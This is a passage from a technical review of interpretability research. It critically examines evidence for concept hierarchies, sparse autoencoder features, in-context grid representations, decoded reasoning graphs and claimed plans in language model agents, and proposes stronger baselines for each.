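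The right angles add less evidence about the model. If each of a concept's words belongs to exactly one of its children, and each concept vector is the plain average of its words' vectors, then the differences between the child vectors and the parent vector, weighted by the number of words in each child, add up to zero. Their weighted average dot product with the parent is therefore exactly 0 for any set of word vectors, and only the spread around 0 can depend on the model. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate, but they describe it as similar to the average.

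Their intervention is not independent evidence either, because it measures the same angles a second time. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changed the log-odds between animal and plant words by 5.1 on average and those between reptile and mammal words by only −0.06. But at the last layer, such a change is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors.

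### A hierarchy that comes from the text

Nava and Wyart (2026) take a middle position in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They call the hierarchical geometry "real and robust" but trace it to how often words appear near each other in text.

They begin with an observation about WordNet. The more links separate two words in the hierarchy, the less often the words occur together, after correcting for how common each word is. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted relation is

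similarity = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of links. Each additional link cuts the similarity by about 71 percent. Nava and Wyart prove that vectors built from such similarities have a particular order to their main directions of variation. After a first direction on which all the words have the same sign, the next separates the largest branches, here plants and animals. Later directions separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

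They tested the prediction on many small trees sampled from WordNet. Vectors from both word2vec (an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words near it in text) and Gemma-2B matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. In Gemma, the match did not depend on whitening. Similarities calculated from the fitted formula alone, without a language model, also reproduced the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues reported.

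This partly answers the critics, because the geometry depends on which words belong together and disappears when the parents are shuffled. But it weakens the case that the model organises concepts this way in order to use them. Testing that claim would require a null model that preserves the co-occurrence statistics, which random vectors don't.

The study is weaker evidence for a tree in particular. If similarity fell with distance along a line, the main directions would also run from broad contrasts to fine ones. Shuffling the labels destroys both lines and trees, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between them. A delta plot could, with the negative logarithm of the similarity as the distance. By the formula, this distance is 1.235d − 0.68, where d is the number of links, and scaling or shifting distances doesn't change delta scores. Squared distances between the vectors would be less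 suitable because they level off. By the formula, words two links apart are already at 92 percent of the maximum squared distance.

### Sparse autoencoders and random directions

A sparse autoencoder is also a decoder, and it returns a sum of a few dictionary directions for any activation, so the sparsity is imposed. Researchers hope the directions match the features the model itself uses, and usually judge this by how well the sum reproduces the activation and how easily people can interpret the directions.

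A sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its data while recovering almost none of the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them, some much more common than others. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. Four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67 percent of the variance.

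For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. The headline scores are close: 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained version on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a concept with a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. However, these scores do not all belong to the same baseline. For BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active entries, the full results were:

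| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure, and the one that matches it on editing is less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any other direction, roughly 30 times the value expected by chance in this model. Raising the minimum to 0.95 lowers that maximum to about 0.3 and the editing score to 0.68. The random directions in the third row have the same covariance as real activations, so they also contain some information about the model.

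Across all the layers, models and designs in the repeated runs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word, but the margins are small. Guessing scores 0.50 on finding a concept, so fixed random directions achieve 87 percent of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual scores, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

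Another check is to train two autoencoders from different random starts and compare their dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited computing power, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between the dictionaries is still within 1.5 percent of the similarity between random ones. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that, after 5 percent of the training steps in a single run, an autoencoder already explained 80 percent of the variance, against 86 percent at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved.

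### Features from untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each dictionary entry from examples and tried to use the description to recognise where the entry was active. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

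Another control gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and scores fell almost to chance. In an ordinary random network, each word keeps its own vector, so an autoencoder can find an entry for "dog", and "the word dog" describes that entry very well. An entry can therefore score well even if the model's training had no part in producing it.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differ in how widely each entry's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread stays low in random models but increases from layer to layer in trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. Interpretability scores also distinguish trained from random models in some cases. They were lower for random copies of the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer models and, with other measures, in models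 trained on chess games.

Other researchers responded mostly to the scoring. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results as valid but thought the automated interpretability pipeline explained part of them. This fits the token-spread result, because a pipeline that gives single-word entries the maximum score can't give a model a higher score for learning anything harder.

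### Grouping by one measure and testing with another

Research on "lobes", large groups of autoencoder features, avoids the circular test from the start of this section. The researchers grouped features by how often they were active in the same passages of text, without looking at the features' directions. One lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics. The directions still predicted the groups, far better than in control tests with shuffled groups or random directions.

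The groups came from one kind of data and the test from another, so the clustering algorithm could not have created the agreement. But the algorithm guaranteed the number of lobes, and features that changed gradually from one topic to the next would pass the same test. The finding also does not explain where the arrangement comes from. Nava and Wyart's work suggests that word co-occurrence is one possible source. Words that occur together tend to receive similar vectors, and features that respond to those words may inherit the similarity.

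## Graphs recovered from prompts and from reasoning

Nava and Wyart traced the hierarchy of concepts to the text that models learn from. Models can also pick up structure from a single prompt. Researchers have reported finding maps of a prompt's words and graphs of the steps in an argument in the activations.

### A grid made of words

In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 by 4 grid. (This is a different Park from the one who studied concept hierarchies.) They took a random walk on the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time, and wrote down each word they reached. They gave the model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, only this list and had it continue the list. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to words next to the current one on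 the grid.

For each word, the researchers averaged its activations over the last 50 words of the prompt. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the 16 averages along their two main directions of variation. When the walk was long enough, the points formed a recognisable grid. They formed a ring when the words came from a ring.

The decoder contributes little to this picture. PCA returns a shapeless cloud for 16 random vectors, so it doesn't favour grids. Researchers usually draw the lines between the points from the true grid, but the points' positions come from the activations. A minimum spanning tree would have obscured the grid, because it can return only 15 of the 24 links. The grid is in the averaged activations, but researchers dispute what puts it there and whether the model uses it.

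Park and colleagues argued that the model rearranges its representations to fit the grid and that this allows it to predict the next word. Their main evidence is timing. They measured how close neighbouring words are with the Dirichlet energy

E = Σᵢ,ⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They also proved that vectors with the lowest possible energy, leaving out degenerate cases, would produce this kind of picture in their first two principal components.

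The model sometimes followed a structure other than the most prominent one. Another experiment used the days of the week, arranged in a new order on a ring. The first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, the model predicted moves on the new ring well.

Park and colleagues also considered whether the model simply copies what it has seen. Their version of copying works perfectly once the required word has appeared, so after l words on a graph of n words its accuracy is

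1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For a grid of 25 words, the formula predicts 98 percent accuracy after only 100 words. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster, so the researchers rejected copying as the explanation. But the comparison rules out only perfect copying after one or two sightings, not copying that improves gradually.

### How copying could draw the grid

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a reply on the blog track of the ICLR machine learning conference, proposes the gradual kind of copying. Transformers use components called attention heads to move information between positions in a text. A previous-token head copies information about each word to the position after it. An induction head uses this information to find what followed the current word earlier and predict it again. If "bird" followed "apple" before,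 these heads make the model more likely to predict "bird" after the next "apple". On a random walk, every word predicted this way is a legal move, so the model doesn't need a map of the graph.

The copying could also create the map. Each activation for "apple" contains some information about the word before it, which is always one of its neighbours on the grid. Averaging over many occurrences therefore gives roughly "apple" plus the average of its neighbours. Arditi tested this idea on 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, replacing every vector eᵢ with

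ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σ eⱼ, with j running over the neighbours N(i)

One round of this turned the shapeless cloud into a clear grid. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so any two of length 1 start at a squared distance of about 2. Among the four words in the middle of the grid, one round reduces the squared distance between neighbours to 1.5 and increases it to 2.25 between diagonal pairs.

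Arditi then removed attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 of them:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | present |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | present |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | gone |

Accuracy fell by more than half while the grid stayed in place, so the grid alone is not enough to predict well. It could still help. Removing the previous-token heads destroys the grid but also deprives the induction heads of their input, so that ablation doesn't show which loss lowered the accuracy.

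Single activations also fit the copying account. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its activation tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

Arditi lists several limits. The simulation adds a neighbour's whole vector, whereas a real head passes on only part of it, and many layers then transform the result. Simple averaging doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt. The experiments also cover only the 4 by 4 grid, where copying pairs of words is enough to do the task.

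### Evidence for a second mechanism

Deleting the grid should do little harm if it is only a by-product. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, found a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the grid across ten walks and removed it from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy at 89.7 percent. With the 32 strongest copying heads already removed, deleting the grid subspace lowered accuracy from 28 to 20 percent, close to the 18.8 percent expected by chance.

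This suggests that the model uses something in that subspace. However, the random control is easy to beat, because Ransome chose the directions along which the averaged activations vary most. A control that removed as much from the activations would show how much of the 20-point drop depends on the grid.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that Llama uses both copying and a representation of the whole graph. They mixed stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring. When the mix was equal, they could recover both shapes from the activations, in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying alone would have produced a single blend.

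Principal components are always perpendicular, though, so that part of the finding is guaranteed. Neighbour averaging might also produce both shapes, because each word's average would contain its neighbours from both graphs. If the two layouts are unrelated, PCA could recover part of each. Running Arditi's simulation on mixed walks would test this.

They also modeled how accuracy grows with context and found that Llama needs more evidence to infer the grid than the ring. They interpret this as a preference for simpler graphs, which they think copying can't explain. But the grid has 48 possible moves, counting both directions, and the ring has 32, so a walk of a given length repeats each ring move more often. That would also help a model whose copying improves gradually with repetition.

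To test causation, Kowalyshyn and colleagues ran the model on a grid walk and a ring walk that ended in the same word, then copied the activation at that word from the grid run into the ring run. A score of 1 means that the ring run's predictions favour the grid as strongly as the grid run's did. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. A score near 1 is almost inevitable at layer 30, because the model has only 32 layers and the copied activation already contains most of the prediction.

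The swap even raised the probability of grid moves that had never occurred in the ring walk. Kowalyshyn and colleagues present this as evidence that the model was not replaying observed moves. But the copied activation came from a run whose 1,400-token prompt probably contained those moves, so induction heads in that run could have supplied them.

Their steering experiment is more convincing. They averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over 1,000 prompts of each kind and added five times this difference to the activations in new ring runs. This moved the predictions 45 percent of the way towards the grid, compared with 2 percent for random vectors of the same length and about −1 percent for vectors calculated from shuffled labels. A single direction can shift the model's preference between the graphs, although it had much less effect on moves absent from the prompt.

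Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested unseen moves without swapping activations. They assigned four words to each position in a 4 by 4 grid, and each step of a walk through the grid showed one of that position's four words at random. They left some pairs of words from neighbouring positions out of the prompt altogether. After a long prompt, Gemma 2 27B still favoured words that would complete these pairs over words from non-neighbouring positions, though less strongly than words it had seen in sequence.

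Exact copying of word pairs can't do this, but a looser form might, because the four words at each position had similar meanings. If "rain" had followed one animal, an induction head that responds to similar words could predict "rain" after another. Assigning unrelated words to each position would remove this possibility. The study also made no interventions, so it doesn't show that predictions of unseen pairs depend on the grid in the activations.

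Given these results, copying is the best-supported explanation for most of the accuracy and much of the picture, but copying exact pairs is unlikely to be the whole mechanism.

### The same grid, used or unused

Continuing a walk requires only local moves, so it is a weak test of whether a model has a usable map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) added a task in which the model had to apply a rule, such as "move two steps down", to a new word. The prompt illustrated the rule with pairs of words after the walk. Open-weight models were right about 40 percent of the time on the 4 by 4 grid. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word instead of a walk, some scored above 75 percent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call the representations "largely inert", meaning that they are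 present in the activations but mostly unavailable for the new task.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 complete demonstrations before the test walk, each with its own walk, rule examples and answer. The words occupied different positions in every demonstration, so the models couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested.

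They also trained a probe to map the activations to a few coordinates, in which neighbouring words should be close together. The probe recovered the test grid about equally well with and without demonstrations. The grid's location in the activations did change, since a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Removing the grid's subspace also did more damage, relative to removing a random subspace of the same size, when the prompt contained demonstrations.

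A researcher who looked only at the recovered grid would therefore have missed that one model could use it and another mostly couldn't. The probe scores also don't help explain where the grid comes from. Matsutani and colleagues compared them with scores on random noise, which were at chance, but Arditi's neighbour-averaged vectors would also beat chance, because averaging brings neighbours closer together.

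### A decoder for reasoning graphs

In the grid experiments, researchers knew the graph and looked for its shape. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the links themselves. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has links that point one way and never form a loop. It suits a proof, where several statements can support a conclusion and one statement can be used more than once.

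Their main data set, ProofWriter, consists of small logic puzzles. In one, the prompt states that Fiona is cold and gives rules such as "If someone is cold then they are green." The question is whether Fiona is nice. The proof runs from cold to green, from green to young, from green and young to smart, from smart to red, and from green and red to nice. It has six statements and seven links.

For each statement in the proof, the researchers gave the model the whole puzzle followed by that statement, then averaged the activations over the statement's tokens. The six averaged activations therefore come from six separate runs. They also chose the statements from the known proof, so the analysis doesn't test whether the model can pick the relevant facts out of the 14 in the puzzle.

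Three linear probes then predict properties of the graph:

- **Depth** is a statement's place in the proof, based on the longest path from it to the final answer. The final answer is deepest.
- **Distance** is the number of links on the longest directed path between two statements.
- **Adjacency** is whether a link joins two statements directly.

The decoder combines the predictions as follows:

1. Take the statement with the greatest predicted depth as the final answer.
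2. Point every possible link from the shallower statement to the deeper one.
3. Give every statement except the final one its best outgoing link, the one with the highest adjacency score.
4. Add any other link with an adjacency score above one threshold and a predicted distance below another.

The output can't contain a loop, because every link points to a deeper statement. It always has a single end point that every other statement leads to. Real proofs have the same features, so the decoder would produce something shaped like a proof even from random activations. Step 3 works much like StructLens, except that it uses predicted depth instead of word order.

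Zhong and colleagues tuned the two thresholds on separate development data to give the best reconstruction score. They left pairs of statements with no directed path between them out of the distance probe's training and testing, because the distance between such statements is undefined. The decoder, however, covers every pair. In a small proof where a and b support d, and c and d support the final answer, s, four of the ten pairs (a–b, a–c, b–c and c–d) have no defined distance. The probe still outputs a number for each of them, but nothing in its training makes that number large enough to exclude the link, so the adjacency probe has to exclude it. The best scores came with fairly loose distance thresholds, which suggests that the distance probe excludes few links anyway.

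### What trivial graphs score

Zhong and colleagues score a decoded graph by the F1 of its links. In the small proof, the true links are a–d, b–d, c–s and d–s. A decoder that ignores the activations and links every statement directly to s would return a–s, b–s, c–s and d–s. Only c–s and d–s are correct, so its precision and recall are both 0.5, and so is its F1.

If the decoder is run on random depths and random adjacency scores, with no links added in step 4, the expected F1 is 0.20. If the depth order is correct but the adjacency scores are still random, the expected F1 rises to 0.52. In that case, statement a is linked at random to one of four deeper statements, b to one of three, c to one of two, and d always to s, so the expected number of correct links is 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.1 out of four.

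Depth can be even more informative on longer proofs. In the Fiona example, linking every statement to the final answer gives an F1 of only 0.33. Linking each statement to the next deepest one gives five links, all correct, and an F1 of 0.83.

The test set shows the same pattern. Of the 6,026 pairs of statements one level apart in depth, 5,425 have a direct link. Across all the pairs that Zhong and colleagues count, there are 6,598 links. Joining every pair one level apart would therefore give a pooled F1 of

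2 × 5,425 / (6,026 + 6,598) ≈ 0.86

This baseline uses the true depths, so it isn't a chance score. But it shows that a decoder could score very well by ranking the statements correctly, without any information about which statement supports which. A probe might get part of the ranking from simple clues. For example, "Fiona is cold" appears word for word in the puzzle and the five conclusions don't, so a probe could identify the starting point just by detecting repeated text.

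### Controls that stop before the decoder

Zhong and colleagues ran three controls: giving the model each statement without the puzzle, replacing the activations with word counts, and shuffling the correct labels. The probes did much better on the real activations than in any control, and had almost no success with shuffled labels. Depth, distance and adjacency are therefore easier to predict when the model has read the puzzle.

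They report these controls only for the separate probes. They ran none of them through the decoder, so the reconstruction scores have no baseline. Their plots of these scores show the best results in the middle layers, around layer 25 of Qwen3-14B. The decoder's recall of links is higher than its precision. In one example, it recovered five of the six true links from the best layer, along with a few false ones.

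Without a decoded baseline, it's unclear how much of this reflects the activations. The three controls and a network with random weights should go through the decoder with newly tuned thresholds. Combining real depth predictions with shuffled adjacency scores would be especially useful, because it would show whether the decoded links contain anything beyond the depth ranking.

On ProofWriter, the reconstruction scores rose as the model wrote out its reasoning in correct answers and stayed fairly flat in incorrect ones. But a correct answer usually contains the steps of the proof, often in order, and the later activations can reflect that text. Decoding a graph from the order in which the statements first appear in the answer would show how much the text alone explains.

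### Steering towards the correct proof

To test whether the structure affects reasoning, Zhong and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's activations while it was answering. After the first 384 tokens, they found where the model had mentioned statements from the correct proof and shifted the activations there slightly, in the direction that brought the three probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. The model then continued from the altered state. In some runs, they repeated the change after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

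They used 121 puzzles that the model had originally got wrong and 121 that it had got right, with three runs of each:

| Steering | Originally wrong: now correct | Originally right: still correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 363 (13%) | 332 of 363 (91%) |
| Once | 63 (17%) | 331 (91%) |
| Twice | 71 (20%) | 336 (93%) |
| Three times | 73 (20%) | 334 (92%) |

Applying steering three times corrected 26 more runs than no steering, a relative gain of 55 percent, without hurting performance on puzzles the model could already solve. Steering changed the selected activations by at most a thousandth of their size at each step.

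However, the only comparison is with no steering. A random change of the same size might also help some failed answers, because a different continuation can hardly make them worse. The correct proof also determines the location and direction of the change, so the intervention gives the model information about the solution. A good control would steer towards a wrong graph with the same shape and the same statements. If that helped equally often, the gain wouldn't depend on which statements are linked.

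### Distances between steps on a path

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) return to trees and pairwise distances. They gave models a drawing of a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. Some questions required two such paths in a row. The main data set has 1,000 questions on trees of three or seven nodes.

One study collected the activations for the node numbers in the model's final answer and reduced them to their ten main directions of variation. One probe mapped these to at most five dimensions, where the straight-line distance between two nodes was meant to match the number of links between them. A second probe predicted each node's depth. Both outperformed baselines with shuffled nodes, especially in the middle and later layers. The most accurate distances came from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model,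 which gave exactly the right path 88.5 percent of the time.

The shuffled baseline doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe relies on word position rather than the tree. Suppose the root is 5, its children are 0 and 3, the children of 0 are 6 and 2, and the children of 3 are 4 and 1. The path from 6 to 4 is "6 0 5 3 4". Any two numbers in this answer are as many links apart in the tree as they are places apart in the text, so a probe could get every distance right from position alone. The match breaks only when the route doubles back. Going from 6 to 2 and then to 5 gives "6 0 2 0 5", where 6 and 5 are four places apart but only two links apart. Half the questions involve a single journey, so their answers don't double back. Shuffling the nodes destroys the connection with position as well as the connection with the tree, so the baseline can't separate the two.

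Position could also explain two findings that Dawes and colleagues count in favour of their interpretation. The first is that the distance probe was more accurate when the model had answered correctly. A probe that relied on position would also do worse on wrong answers, because consecutive numbers in a wrong path may not be neighbours in the tree. The second is that the distance probe, trained on trees with one or two levels below the root, kept a high correlation on trees with three or four. Position along a path matches distance in larger trees too. The depth probe, which can't rely on this match, had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 on the larger trees.

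A fairer null would use activations from the same positions in other answers, as the control for syntax trees does. Dawes and colleagues could also test only pairs whose position and tree distance disagree.

### Removing the probes' subspace

Dawes and colleagues removed the directions used by both probes and had the model answer again. In the tree task, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six main directions of variation in the model's written reasoning. Removing the six main directions for the node numbers lowered accuracy more. The probes' directions lie within the ten that contain about 90 percent of the variation, so part of the drop may come from how much variation the ablation removes.

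They then applied the method to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Here the nodes are steps in the model's written reasoning, and another language model decides which earlier steps each one depends on. They removed the distance probe's subspace and, for comparison, a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the fall in accuracy on problems that the model had originally solved, and the numbers of problems that these percentages correspond to:

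| Model | Distance subspace | Random subspace | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B reasoning model | 5.49 points | 2.75 points | 20 against 10, of 364 |
| 14B chat model | 33.77 points | 6.23 points | 103 against 19, of 305 |

The result for the reasoning model is based on a difference of ten problems. The effect on the chat model is much larger, but Dawes and colleagues interpret it as a sign that this model is more fragile, not that it represents hierarchy better. Neither comparison ensures that the random subspace removes as much as the subspace it is compared with.

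On another benchmark, HiBench, the reasoning model had to find the common ancestor of two nodes in a tree. Removing the probes' subspace made 16 of its 33 correct answers wrong and corrected 16 wrong ones, so accuracy didn't change. Removing a random subspace made nine correct answers wrong and corrected 11 wrong ones. The probes' directions evidently matter for the answers, but it's hard to see why deleting a representation of the tree would correct so many of them.

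### Whether the distances could support a tree

Dawes and colleagues decode distances but don't build a tree from them. In the tree task, their best probe has a mean squared error of 0.40, or a typical error of about 0.63 links. This exceeds the spanning tree's safety radius of half a link, though the recovered tree may still be right in many cases. But for a single journey, the right answer is just a chain in the order of the text.

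The distances predicted for the mathematics problems are far too inaccurate to recover a graph. For the reasoning model, the best correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.29 on correctly solved problems, so the predictions account for about 8 percent of the variance. If the true distances have a standard deviation of one link and the probe adds independent, normally distributed errors, this correlation implies errors with a standard deviation of about 3.3 links. Two directly linked steps would then appear closer than two steps two links apart only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

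Better distances wouldn't solve the problem entirely, because the reasoning graphs are generally not trees. If a step depends on two earlier steps, the links can form a loop when their directions are ignored, and a spanning tree must then leave out a true link. The chat model's graphs are short, and many steps depend on the one immediately before, so joining each step to the next would recover many of the links without any activations.

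## Judging claims that a model holds a plan or a goal

The tree distances and reasoning graphs in the previous section describe how nodes or statements relate to one another. A claim that a model holds a plan goes further, because it is also about what the model will do and why. People use the word "plan" for several different things, and each needs its own evidence. Take an agent that walks through a maze towards an exit:

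| Claim | What it means in the maze | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A probe can predict the agent's later moves from its activations | Better accuracy than a decoder that sees only the prompt, and than simple rules such as repeating one move |
| Organisation | The activations contain a route, not just facts from which a probe can work out the moves | The probe identifies which of several equally good routes the agent will take |
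| Guidance | The agent moves as it does because of that route | Replacing the route in the activations makes the agent follow the new one, and random changes of equal size don't |
| Goal | The agent is after the exit, and would be in other mazes too | One target explains its choices where rival goals would lead to different ones, and editing the target redirects them |

A probe's success at predicting future tokens is, alone, weak evidence that a model holds a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that if a model always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many future tokens although the task needs no planning.

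Hanna and Ameisen also tested a more realistic case, in which they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama-3 8B would choose, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10 percent of the time and usually kept its original choice. The activations at that token evidently did not determine the choice, which may depend on several positions at once.

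### Ten moves at once

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent much like the one in the maze. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text grid showing walls, the agent's position and a goal square. At each step, the model saw the current grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The researchers recorded activations just before the reasoning and just after it, before the first move. They trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the next ten moves.

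Arghal and colleagues used a decoder with ten slots, one per move, that predicts all the moves at once from the same activations. They did this because a decoder that predicts one move at a time, with its own earlier guesses as input, could produce a sensible ten-move route even if the activations contained only the next move. If that move were "right", the decoder could rely on what usually follows it in the training runs, which is another move to the right or a turn, and hardly ever a step back. Nearly all of the route would then come from the decoder.

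The best version predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of runs. Random guessing among four directions would get N moves right with probability 0.25ᴺ, or about 0.1 percent for five moves. Arghal and colleagues use this as their baseline and conclude that the activations contain information about upcoming sequences of moves.

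However, that baseline assumes that each move is independent of the last, and an agent on a grid often keeps going in the same direction. Predicting all ten moves at once doesn't prevent the decoder from exploiting this, because every slot can read the same next move from the activations and output it. Suppose a decoder did only that, and the agent kept its direction 65 percent of the time. The chance of getting five moves right would be 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or 7.4 percent:

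| Moves all correct | Random guessing | Next move repeated | Reported, before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 3.1% | 3.8% |

The 65 percent is only an illustration, and Arghal and colleagues don't report the real rate. The important number is how many runs begin with five identical moves, which anyone with the recorded runs could count. If about 18 percent do, and the decoder predicts their first move as well as it does for other runs, repeating the predicted move already gives 7.3 percent.

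After the reasoning, the first move was much easier to predict, but the five-move score was lower. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from longer plans towards the next move. The later decoder may instead have used the activations poorly. With 66.5 percent accuracy on the first move, a decoder that repeated its predicted first move five times would beat 7.3 percent if 11 percent of runs began with five identical moves. The counts are also small, since 7.3 percent is at most 22 of the 300 test runs. The average plan is 4.93 moves long, so scores for longer sequences also depend on how one counts runs that have already ended.

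Arghal and colleagues varied the decoder's size to check that it wasn't solving the maze by itself. A decoder with four layers did no better overall than one with two, which they take as evidence that the routes come from the activations. This is some evidence, but a larger decoder trained on 3,000 runs may also do worse because it overfits.

Even if a decoder beat the repeated-move baseline, it might be reading the positions of the agent and the goal rather than a plan. The model chooses every move after a new prompt and new reasoning, so the "plan" used for scoring is just the list of moves it went on to make. If the activations contain those positions, a decoder can predict many of the moves whether or not the model has planned beyond the first. Grids with two equally short routes would distinguish a plan from positions, because the positions don't determine which route the agent will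 take. Arghal and colleagues built such grids for another experiment but did not run the plan decoder on them.

### A map that a linear probe could not have found

Arghal and colleagues looked for a map in the model's activations. Their probe takes an activation vector h and the coordinates (x, y) of one cell, and predicts whether that cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every cell produces a map. A nonlinear probe classified roughly 70 to 76 percent of cells correctly. On 11 by 11 grids, it reached 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. They conclude from this difference that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

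The form of the linear probe is enough to explain its failure. For each type of cell, it calculates a score

w·h + ax + by + c

The activations enter only through w·h, which is the same for every cell of a given grid, so they can make "wall" more likely only in every cell at once. This probe could not have located the goal even if the model encoded its position perfectly linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a proper test.

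The nonlinear probe can combine activations with coordinates, but it can also learn from coordinates alone. In the example grids, the outer edge is always wall, which makes up 40 of the 121 cells (33 percent) on an 11 by 11 grid. Giving the probe activations from a different grid of the same size would show how much of its accuracy comes from such regularities. These regularities can't explain all of its accuracy, because the agent and the goal move from grid to grid, and the cell with the highest goal score was still on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

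Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the agent's mistakes would be correct moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent on average were right on the decoded one. The researchers suggest that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But on an open grid, a goal placed at random would make any given move correct about half the time.

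Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9 percent of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded map. If the agent acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoder, which had to choose one position for the agent and one for the goal.

They therefore allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for each, and the agreement rose above that for the real grid. If a move counts as correct when it suits any candidate, adding candidates cannot lower agreement. On an open grid, a goal to the upper right makes "up" and "right" correct, and adding a candidate to the lower left makes all four directions correct. The control is to use the same number of candidates, spread out in the same way, from the decoded map of another grid. It would also help to report how often a random move counts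 as correct. If the agent's moves agree 95 percent of the time and random moves agree 90 percent of the time, the larger candidate set explains very little.

### Swapping the grid inside the model

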